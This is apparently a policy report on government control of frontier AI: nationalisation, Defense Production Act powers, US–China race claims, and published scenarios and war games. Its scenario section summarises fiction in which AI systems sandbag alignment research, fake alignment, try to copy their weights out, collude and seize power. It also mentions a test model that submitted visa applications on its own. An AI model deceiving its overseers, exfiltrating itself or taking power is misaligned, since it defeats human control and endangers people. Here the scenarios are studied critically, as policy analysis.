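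Gibbons argues that AI would cause harm differently from nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a leader orders its use. An AI company can release a model to everyone, which has no nuclear equivalent, and the harm comes later from people who use it to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons. Controls on who may order the use of AI would therefore leave much of the danger unaddressed.

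Aschenbrenner partly concedes the point about private ownership. Companies make components for American nuclear weapons but aren't allowed to possess a finished one, and he notes that the AI project he describes would be far more private than any earlier programme for a weapon of mass destruction. Private origins make a state monopoly more expensive and legally harder, but not impossible. The nuclear analogy helps more to explain why a government might want control than to predict what form that control would take.

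### Nationalisation without an arms race

A government could also take over AI companies for reasons that have little to do with China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that a few untrustworthy billionaires should not control a weapon of mass destruction that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps their lives. As one example, he cites a draft bill from Anthropic that he says would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

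After readers took the column as a call for a bailout, Ackerman (2026) clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. For him, the question is whether the public or the owners are sovereign. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version, in which the government would own half of each large AI company.

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them, and that officials who own part of the industry would end up choosing the firms, the technical approaches and the uses. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

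Thierer's argument is strongest while many firms can still compete. If compute costs leave only two or three companies at the frontier, nationalisation would destroy less experimentation than he suggests, though it would still end the remaining competition. Ackerman explains why private control is dangerous, but not why the same power would be safer with the security agencies he also distrusts.

### From private companies to one merged project

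A range of arrangements lies between a private oligopoly and a single state project, and the US government would need different legal powers for each.

| Arrangement | What the government gains | Main legal route | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies that report to the state | Knowledge of training runs and safety tests | Information-gathering under the Defense Production Act | Gives no veto |
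| Vetting before release | Influence over which models come out, and when | Voluntary agreements, or a new law | Companies can leave a voluntary scheme |
| Defence contracts | Access to models, on agreed terms | Ordinary purchasing, plus priority orders | Companies can refuse the terms |
| Chosen companies | A say in who gets chips, power and military work | Compelled contracts, allocation orders, shareholdings | Courts have barely tested the broadest powers |
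| One merged project | Direction of the research itself | A new act of Congress, with money | Cost, compensation and lawsuits |

Most discussion centres on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* describes the act as a collection of separate authorities, some of them narrow, though many people think of it as a power to nationalise companies.

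Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains how the Act's powers apply to AI. The mildest lets the government demand information, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training and safety tests. Another, which is well established, makes companies fill government orders first. For an AI company, this would mean supplying the Pentagon before other customers, but with the same model it sells to them.

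The powers to compel contracts and allocate goods go much further. The president can make a company accept work, and can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but has hardly used the allocation power since. In principle, it could use that power to steer chips or electricity to a favoured AI developer.

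It isn't clear that the Defense Production Act (DPA) could force a company to make something new. Rozenshtein compares two demands that the Pentagon might have made in its February 2026 dispute with Anthropic. If the government wanted the existing model without the company's contractual limits on its use, it could argue that only the terms had changed, not the product. Retraining the model to remove its safety restrictions looks much more like ordering a new product. By default, the regulations let companies refuse orders for items they don't supply, and forced retraining would also raise unsettled questions about free speech. Taking over a company's researchers, weights and future work would go further, so the DPA looks like a poor basis for a merged project.

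The government may not need to win such a case, because a company that disobeys a DPA order risks criminal penalties and might cooperate to avoid them. The Pentagon can also use its purchasing power, as it did when it dropped the DPA threat and moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Lawfare reported that the designation came with a six-month transition, during which Anthropic would keep serving the military.

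The legal basis for government ownership is weaker. As Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts, President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. The Trump administration has avoided that problem by taking stakes in companies such as Intel with their consent. Even with consent, the government's authority can be unclear because the DPA doesn't mention equity. Ackerman's plan to use the act to confiscate companies without payment would face both of these obstacles, as well as the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation when the government takes private property.

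*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported in September that the act was due to expire in December 2026, and that experts warned nobody had tested such tools against frontier models. Without the act, a government could still use contracts and persuasion but would lose its main way of compelling a company quickly.

### What would a national project buy?

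*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated how much such a project could achieve if law and politics were no obstacle. It based the budget on peak annual spending on two earlier American projects. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025, and the Apollo programme at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

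They assumed the government would spend the Apollo amount every year for three years, with 80% going on hardware whose performance per dollar rose 30% a year. Running those chips for 100 days would allow a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and calculated that pooling most of America's AI chips, the equivalent of 27 million H100s, would allow 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, which is around 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the trend.

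Berg and Ho estimated the electricity needed at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, and thought a determined government could find it. Their estimate may be too low. Dean expected AI data centres to need 550 watts for each H100-equivalent added in 2027, or about 15 gigawatts for 27 million of them. A project would also need time for smaller test runs before a large one, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

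A budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo is no longer extraordinary. According to Dean, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta announced a combined $320 billion of spending for 2025, or about 1% of GDP. Not all of it was for AI. Dean expected $183 billion to go on AI servers, or 0.6% of GDP, which is above the Manhattan Project's share but below Apollo's. He projected that worldwide spending on AI data centres would reach $600 billion in 2026, nearly two and a half times the Apollo figure. A government could still add money, but pooling the companies' existing chips would be a more distinctive contribution.

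If four equal developers merged, the new project would have four times the compute that each had alone. If the leader's compute would otherwise have grown G-fold a year, the merger would bring forward ln 4 / ln G years of growth. With Dean's G of 3.4, that is about 14 months. Berg and Ho cite fourfold annual growth for the largest training runs, which gives 12 months. They separately estimate that consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, putting it about a year ahead of where it would otherwise be.

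The answer changes if the companies are unequal or growth slows. If the leader already has 40% of the combined compute, the merger gives it only 2.5 times as much.

| Yearly growth in the leader's compute | Gain from merging four equal developers | Gain if the leader already has 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold (world stock grows, leader's share stays fixed) | 21 months | 14 months |
| 3.4-fold (Dean's forecast) | 14 months | 9 months |
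| 4-fold (Berg and Ho's trend) | 12 months | 8 months |

These are months of compute growth rather than AI progress, which also depends on better algorithms. A merged project would also gain from sharing the companies' secret methods. The gain in compute from merging the four companies happens only once.

Pooling compute could be more valuable once AI does the research. In the previous section's model, quadrupling research compute makes software progress 2.3 times as fast if λ is 0.6, and four times as fast if λ is 1. A government that waits until an intelligence explosion is under way would therefore have the strongest reason to merge the companies just when an interruption would set back progress the most.

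A merger would probably also interrupt research. The companies' chips are in different places and have different designs. Google uses its own, and Anthropic has a large cluster of Amazon's, so software written for one company's machines may run badly on another's. If moving people and systems delayed research by six months, the project would lose over two-fifths of the 14 months it had gained.

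## How far have the United States and China gone down this road?

By December 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government had merged its AI companies, and neither openly ran a frontier project of its own. Both had become more involved in the industry, but some of the four conditions had advanced further than others. There is little evidence that the Chinese government is racing to superintelligence, although the race is the condition people talk about most.

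### Rapid progress and the chips behind it

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from American companies, and even there the speed-up seemed too small in September to start an intelligence explosion. The best open-weight models in December 2026 were Chinese, and they trailed the best public American models by some months. The real gap is probably wider, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and it would grow if those companies automated their research first.

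China's main handicap is compute, partly because of American export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) traces how the controls grew from measures against particular firms into the rules of October 2022, which targeted the hardware that frontier AI depends on. The United States added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment and technical support, which makes it harder for China to build replacements.

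The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export rules. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of what a good team can do with the chips the controls allowed than of what it could do without those chips, and it doesn't show that export controls are ineffective.

The Trump administration has since loosened the controls. In July 2025 it released an AI action plan with the tagline "Winning the Race", yet it let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which annoyed national-security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). It later allowed exports of another Nvidia chip, the H200, with conditions. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as if it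 were in a race.

Beijing hasn't behaved that way either. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain an alleged hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied. A commentary that August from UTS (2025), the University of Technology Sydney, predicted bans on government and defence purchases and a harder push for self-sufficiency. A government sprinting towards superintelligence would presumably want every chip it could get. One that expected a long contest might accept less compute for a while so as to stop depending on its rival. (The summons may also have been a bargaining tactic in trade talks.)

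Huawei's Ascend 910C is a leading domestic alternative. In May 2025, UTS (2025) rated it as comparable to top American chips. But the controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to produce enough 910Cs.

### Is Washington racing?

Two years after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, no such programme is publicly known. The closest is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump unveiled in November 2025. In his order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), is to use AI to accelerate scientific discovery.

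Trump's statements about AI shifted during 2026. On 21 May he postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that". The historian Niall Ferguson recounts the episode in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) and calls the version Trump signed on 2 June "watered-down". On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he hosted technology executives at the White House to announce a safety accord, and on 4 October he announced a task force.

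In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His tone on risk changed more than his position on regulation. He accepted voluntary measures in June and September, and in both May and November he made competition with China the limit on what he would accept.

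On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). An American official who talks about winning in "super intelligence" may therefore just mean AI.

Some of Trump's advisers don't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI "czar", saw a race for market share, in which winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". The Biden administration had worried more about who would reach AGI first. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist, describes how a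 general concern about misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, until a single policy combined helping American companies pursue AGI with slowing China down.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In the most recent academic assessment, from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", though they limit part of this judgement to what China says and does in public.

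Chinese planning documents support them. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It is mainly about getting AI into ordinary industries, to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a widely useful tool than the finishing line of a race.

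Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks China's focus on adopting AI suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data but fewer advanced chips. Chinese scientists disagree about whether scaling up language models leads to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that real AGI will have to interact with the physical world.

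Documents and interviews can mislead, since a government would leave a secret programme out of its five-year plan. Its use of compute is harder to hide. A state-led attempt at AGI would need an enormous number of chips in a few places, and Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to centralise compute. This seems to be the best single piece of evidence against a Chinese sprint, although it can't rule out a small programme preparing for one.

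There is some evidence on the other side. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. The funding and the travel advice would both make sense for a government that considers AI strategically important, whether it wants superintelligence first or a strong, independent industry.

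Transformer also compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. This probably exaggerates the difference in ambition, because Zhipu is a start-up and a company like Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. But American companies spend far more on data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses instead.

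The United States and China were not in a race in December 2026 by the Centre for Future Generations' strict definition, which requires both governments to launch big projects in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. There was a race by the looser definition, but it was mainly between companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who wrote that "the race to AGI that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Niall Ferguson disagrees, and sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. His claim about the superpowers is easier to defend if they are competing over chips, markets and military uses of AI than if they are competing to build superintelligence.

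### Who promotes the race story, and why?

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon used these fears to argue against restrictions. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. *When the Chips Are Down* (Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2026) examines how the technology industry used this argument, and one of its four authors set out much of the paper's case in Transformer.

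The people who promote the arms-race story want quite different policies. The head of the defence contractor Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, while his company sought Pentagon work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that China could overtake America militarily if it built powerful AI first, and called for tighter export controls. Nvidia called the same controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". People use the same story to argue for both withholding chips and selling them, so it can't be very informative about China.

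The argument that America must beat China is most commonly used against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI action plan. It gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster and to relax copyright rules. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, makes a similar argument and had raised more than $125 million in a year, according to a press report that Niall Ferguson cites.

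Both major American parties accept the framing of AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them patronage from their own government and perhaps from others.

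Claims about a Chinese AGI project have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

A self-interested claim can still be true, and many of these people seem to believe what they say. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and then started an investment fund that now manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in companies that would profit from the build-out he recommended. That doesn't make his argument any better or worse. Transformer also discloses an interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), paid for work at two of the think tanks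 that the article credits with shaping Biden's export controls. The article is critical of that policy, so the funding doesn't seem to have softened it.

Even if the story of a race is wrong about China today, belief in it could make it true. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed out that the American action plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", which made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. The evidence so far is more anecdote than data, but this is how we would expect fear and secrecy to start reinforcing each other.

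### How much control does each government have?

Frontier AI development in the United States is already concentrated in a few companies, more because of cost than policy. The government has little financial leverage over those companies. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but early beneficiaries included Scale AI and the software company Palantir, which don't build the leading models. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts are worth at most 0.25% of the $320 billion that four large technology companies planned to spend that year.

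Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Since then, the government has threatened to use the Defense Production Act against AI developers but has not done so. The Pentagon, for example, made such a threat in its dispute with Anthropic and then dropped it.

Developers' participation is voluntary under the order that Trump signed on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order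 after postponement last month* (2026). The section of the order that sets out these arrangements can't be used to create a mandatory licence or permit.

The threshold is an odd one for a takeoff because it depends on cyber skills, whereas the ability that could start an intelligence explosion is AI research. The two may well go together, since both need strong programming, but the scheme would not require anyone to notice if one improved without the other.

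In September six of the companies made broader promises by signing the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding" and the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

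On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

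*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and discussed no new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for laboratories to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

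That same week the Force's leaders told AI companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. It isn't clear what they could do to a company that stayed silent. In November the Force turned to incentives, urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

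Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House now sees AI as a security matter. But the Force doesn't direct anyone's research, and the government has few people to check what companies tell it. Its main centre for AI standards has a budget of $10 million, which Niall Ferguson notes is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory can earn.

China's government has a much firmer hold on its companies. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes them as private firms "effectively subordinated to State objectives". It also says that American federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model by asserting state influence over everything from chips to applications. This is compatible with Niall Ferguson's view that Washington has chosen not to regulate AI, because a government can promote and steer an industry without restricting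 what it builds.

China has a stronger state than the United States, but its AI effort is less concentrated for now, with several developers and no central pool of compute. If its leaders decided to centralise, they could probably merge projects faster than Washington, which would need new legislation and would face lawsuits. Merging projects would not fix China's shortage of chips.

### What is secret?

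Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has anything like the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes. American companies sell their models to the public and publish test results, though they keep their methods and some of their best models to themselves. The June order introduces the first official secrecy. Its cyber benchmark is classified, and developers who share an unreleased model can expect protections against leaks and insiders. The NSA may therefore learn things about a model's abilities that neither the public nor most of the developer's staff know.

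In China, the warning against travel to the United States keeps what researchers know from foreigners, but it doesn't compartmentalise their work. Chinese companies also publish model weights that their American rivals would keep secret. UTS describes this as a selective policy that allows open weights where they help to spread domestic technology and imposes tight controls in finance, transport and public services. Publishing weights doesn't reveal the training data or the failed experiments, so these companies are less open than they look. But a government that thought it was in a sprint for superintelligence would have a strong reason to stop the releases, and whether they continue is one of the easier signs to watch.

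| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid, AI-driven progress | Partly holds: AI does a growing share of research, but the speed-up is still modest | Partly holds: public models are some months behind, with less compute |
| Race | Holds between companies; partly holds for the government, which talks of a race but sells chips to its rival | Partly holds: some companies want AGI, while the state puts adoption and self-sufficiency first |
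| Centralisation | Partly holds: a few companies lead, with no national project | Partly holds: strong state direction, but several developers and no pooled compute |
| Compartmentalisation | Partly holds: unreleased models and classified tests, but no known secret programme | Mostly does not hold: many open weights, despite limits on travel |

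## How do published scenarios and war games say it would unfold?

The four conditions had never fully held together by December 2026, so fiction and role-play are the only ways to see how they would interact. The best-known storyline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

### AI 2027, up to the fork

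*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 model helps the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than it would without AI. A few months later, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to a secure zone beside a nuclear power plant.

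In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house in January 2027 because it triples the pace of algorithmic progress and might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. The only people who know its full abilities are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials, and the Chinese spies who infiltrated OpenBrain years earlier. In February, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president only adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. China then steals Agent-2's weights.

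AI takes over the research between March and September. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, but 200,000 copies of it make algorithms improve only four times as fast, because coding is not the only bottleneck. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Meanwhile, the US government becomes more involved. OpenBrain's staff need security clearances, and some who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain tells Britain nothing, because it promised to share models before "deployment" and takes that to mean only public release. By August the White House has contingency plans to give OpenBrain its American competitors' data centres, and has asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese ones.

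Then the safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against OpenBrain. Adding random noise to a model should make it worse, but it makes Agent-4 better at some alignment research (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), as if Agent-4 had been holding back. Tools that read its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and takeover, though these tools can give false alarms. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

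### The two endings

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, and the president refuses because America is winning. Both countries then let their AIs run a military build-up. In 2029 they agree to replace the two systems with a jointly designed one, but the AIs have written the agreement to serve their own interests. The new system kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

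In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research, catch the copies telling contradictory lies, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead, the president closes the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sells OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. In this ending, a small committee of humans keeps control of AI.

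The two branches start from the same facts, and only two of the ten committee members have to switch sides to get from one to the other. This is effective storytelling, but it could make the outcome seem to depend more on one meeting than it would. The slowdown ending also needs a lot to go right after the vote. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

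### The same events in a different order

In *Arms race*, the storyline by Özcan and colleagues that is closest to the full scenario, the state steps in before AI takes over the research. In mid-2026 the leading company, FrontierAI, shows the National Security Council a model that finds unknown security holes in widely used software. The president responds by starting a secret project in government data centres. FrontierAI wants to be the only partner, but the president includes all three leading companies.

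China finds out quickly, pools its own companies' compute and stops publishing weights. In 2027 it steals FrontierAI's models with an insider's help. The Americans discover the theft but keep quiet. China catches up by June, then falls behind again because it lacks the infrastructure and know-how to make full use of the stolen models. By mid-2028 its leaders expect America to reach superhuman AI within months, and they offer a pause on military AI linked to their actions over Taiwan. Washington refuses because nobody could verify it. China then either invades Taiwan, which leads to a war run largely by machines, or blockades it, which leads to a nuclear standoff and a shaky truce with outside inspectors.

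*Take-off*, from the same set, has no state-run project. Both governments support their favourite companies with chips, subsidies and classified data. FrontierAI keeps its newest model for internal use in 2027, and by summer 2028 it and its Chinese rival have automated nearly all their research. Both companies also release powerful open-weight models, and terrorists later use one to plan an attack with an engineered virus. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations. The scenario has two endings. In one, the AIs have broadly accepted human goals. In the other, they were only pretending, and they seize power in 2032, when it is too late for any vote to change the result. Nobody knows at the time which is the case.

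GO-Science also has a scenario called *Take-Off*, but it describes the world in 2030 instead of telling a story. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and China has fully nationalised its AI sector. The US government gets the best systems first, its closest intelligence allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. The leading AI has picked up hidden goals in training and controls critical systems. A leaked memo here too describes the AI's apparent attempt to copy its weights to an outside server, but officials under pressure from the race dismiss it.

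| Storyline | AI takes over research | The state steps in | Secrecy tightens | The outcome forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | March to September 2027 | By degrees from February 2027 | January 2027 | October 2027, with a vote on Agent-4 |
| *Arms race* (Özcan and colleagues) | Partly, by mid-2028 | Second half of 2026, with a secret project | At the same time | Mid-2028, over Taiwan |
| *Take-off* (Özcan and colleagues) | Late 2027 to summer 2028 | From 2026, as a backer | 2027, for the newest models only | 2030, on what the AIs really want |
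| *Take-Off* (GO-Science) | By 2029 | By 2030, with a merged partnership | By 2030, with access in stages | No fork |

RAND, an American research organisation, covers a wider range of outcomes. Its paper *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues) sets out eight scenarios, three of which geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves everyone else behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. Unlike in "The New '90s", both sides centralise in *Arms race* and neither dominates, so the outcome probably depends on whether a rival can centralise as well.

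### What can a scenario show?

People make these scenarios in two different ways. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* forwards, one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next. When the team reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback. The stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the scenario as a forecast.

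GO-Science built its first set of scenarios, in 2023, from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 update added a sixth uncertainty and scores each from 1 to 5. *Take-Off* gets 5 for capability and 1 for both security and international cooperation. The GO-Science scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test a policy by adding it. Given this omission and the selection for diversity, one disaster in a set of five doesn't mean a 20% chance of disaster.

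Even a careful forecast becomes less likely with every added detail. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted this trade-off in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, and said the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thinks specific hypotheses are worth working through even when they are unlikely.

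The scenarios' detail shows how one choice depends on another, which a general statement that "theft is likely" would miss. In both *AI 2027* and *Arms race*, China can probably steal weights only once before security improves, so its leaders have to choose between stealing a mediocre model now and waiting for a better one that they may not be able to steal.

The storylines aren't independent. In *AI 2027*, officials fear that a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", and GO-Science uses nearly the same words a year later. Leaked memos, AIs that say they have already tested a researcher's idea, and rival AIs that merge into a compromise successor also appear in more than one scenario. The agreement shows that several groups thought the same story plausible enough to reuse, which is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

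### War games

In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and other actors, and respond to one another's moves. A player who is trying to win chooses China's response to an American project, whereas a writer working alone has to invent it.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 war games while writing *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* credits them with forcing everyone to be much more concrete than in ordinary discussion, and with giving the team a better sense of the strategic landscape. Because the games helped shape the scenario, they aren't an independent test of it.

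Intelligence Rising is a longer-running game in which teams act as governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise the game's world. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the direction of play.

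In RAND's "Day After AGI" series, players advise the American government on a crisis that has just begun. In one scenario, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on another, "Two Moonshots". Players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to get it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

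This result is the most useful because it concerns how people reason, which researchers can observe directly in a game. It suggests that a vague term like "AGI" could lead a real government to rush. If officials hear the term and assume a decisive lead is at stake, they may skip the procedures that would have tested that assumption.

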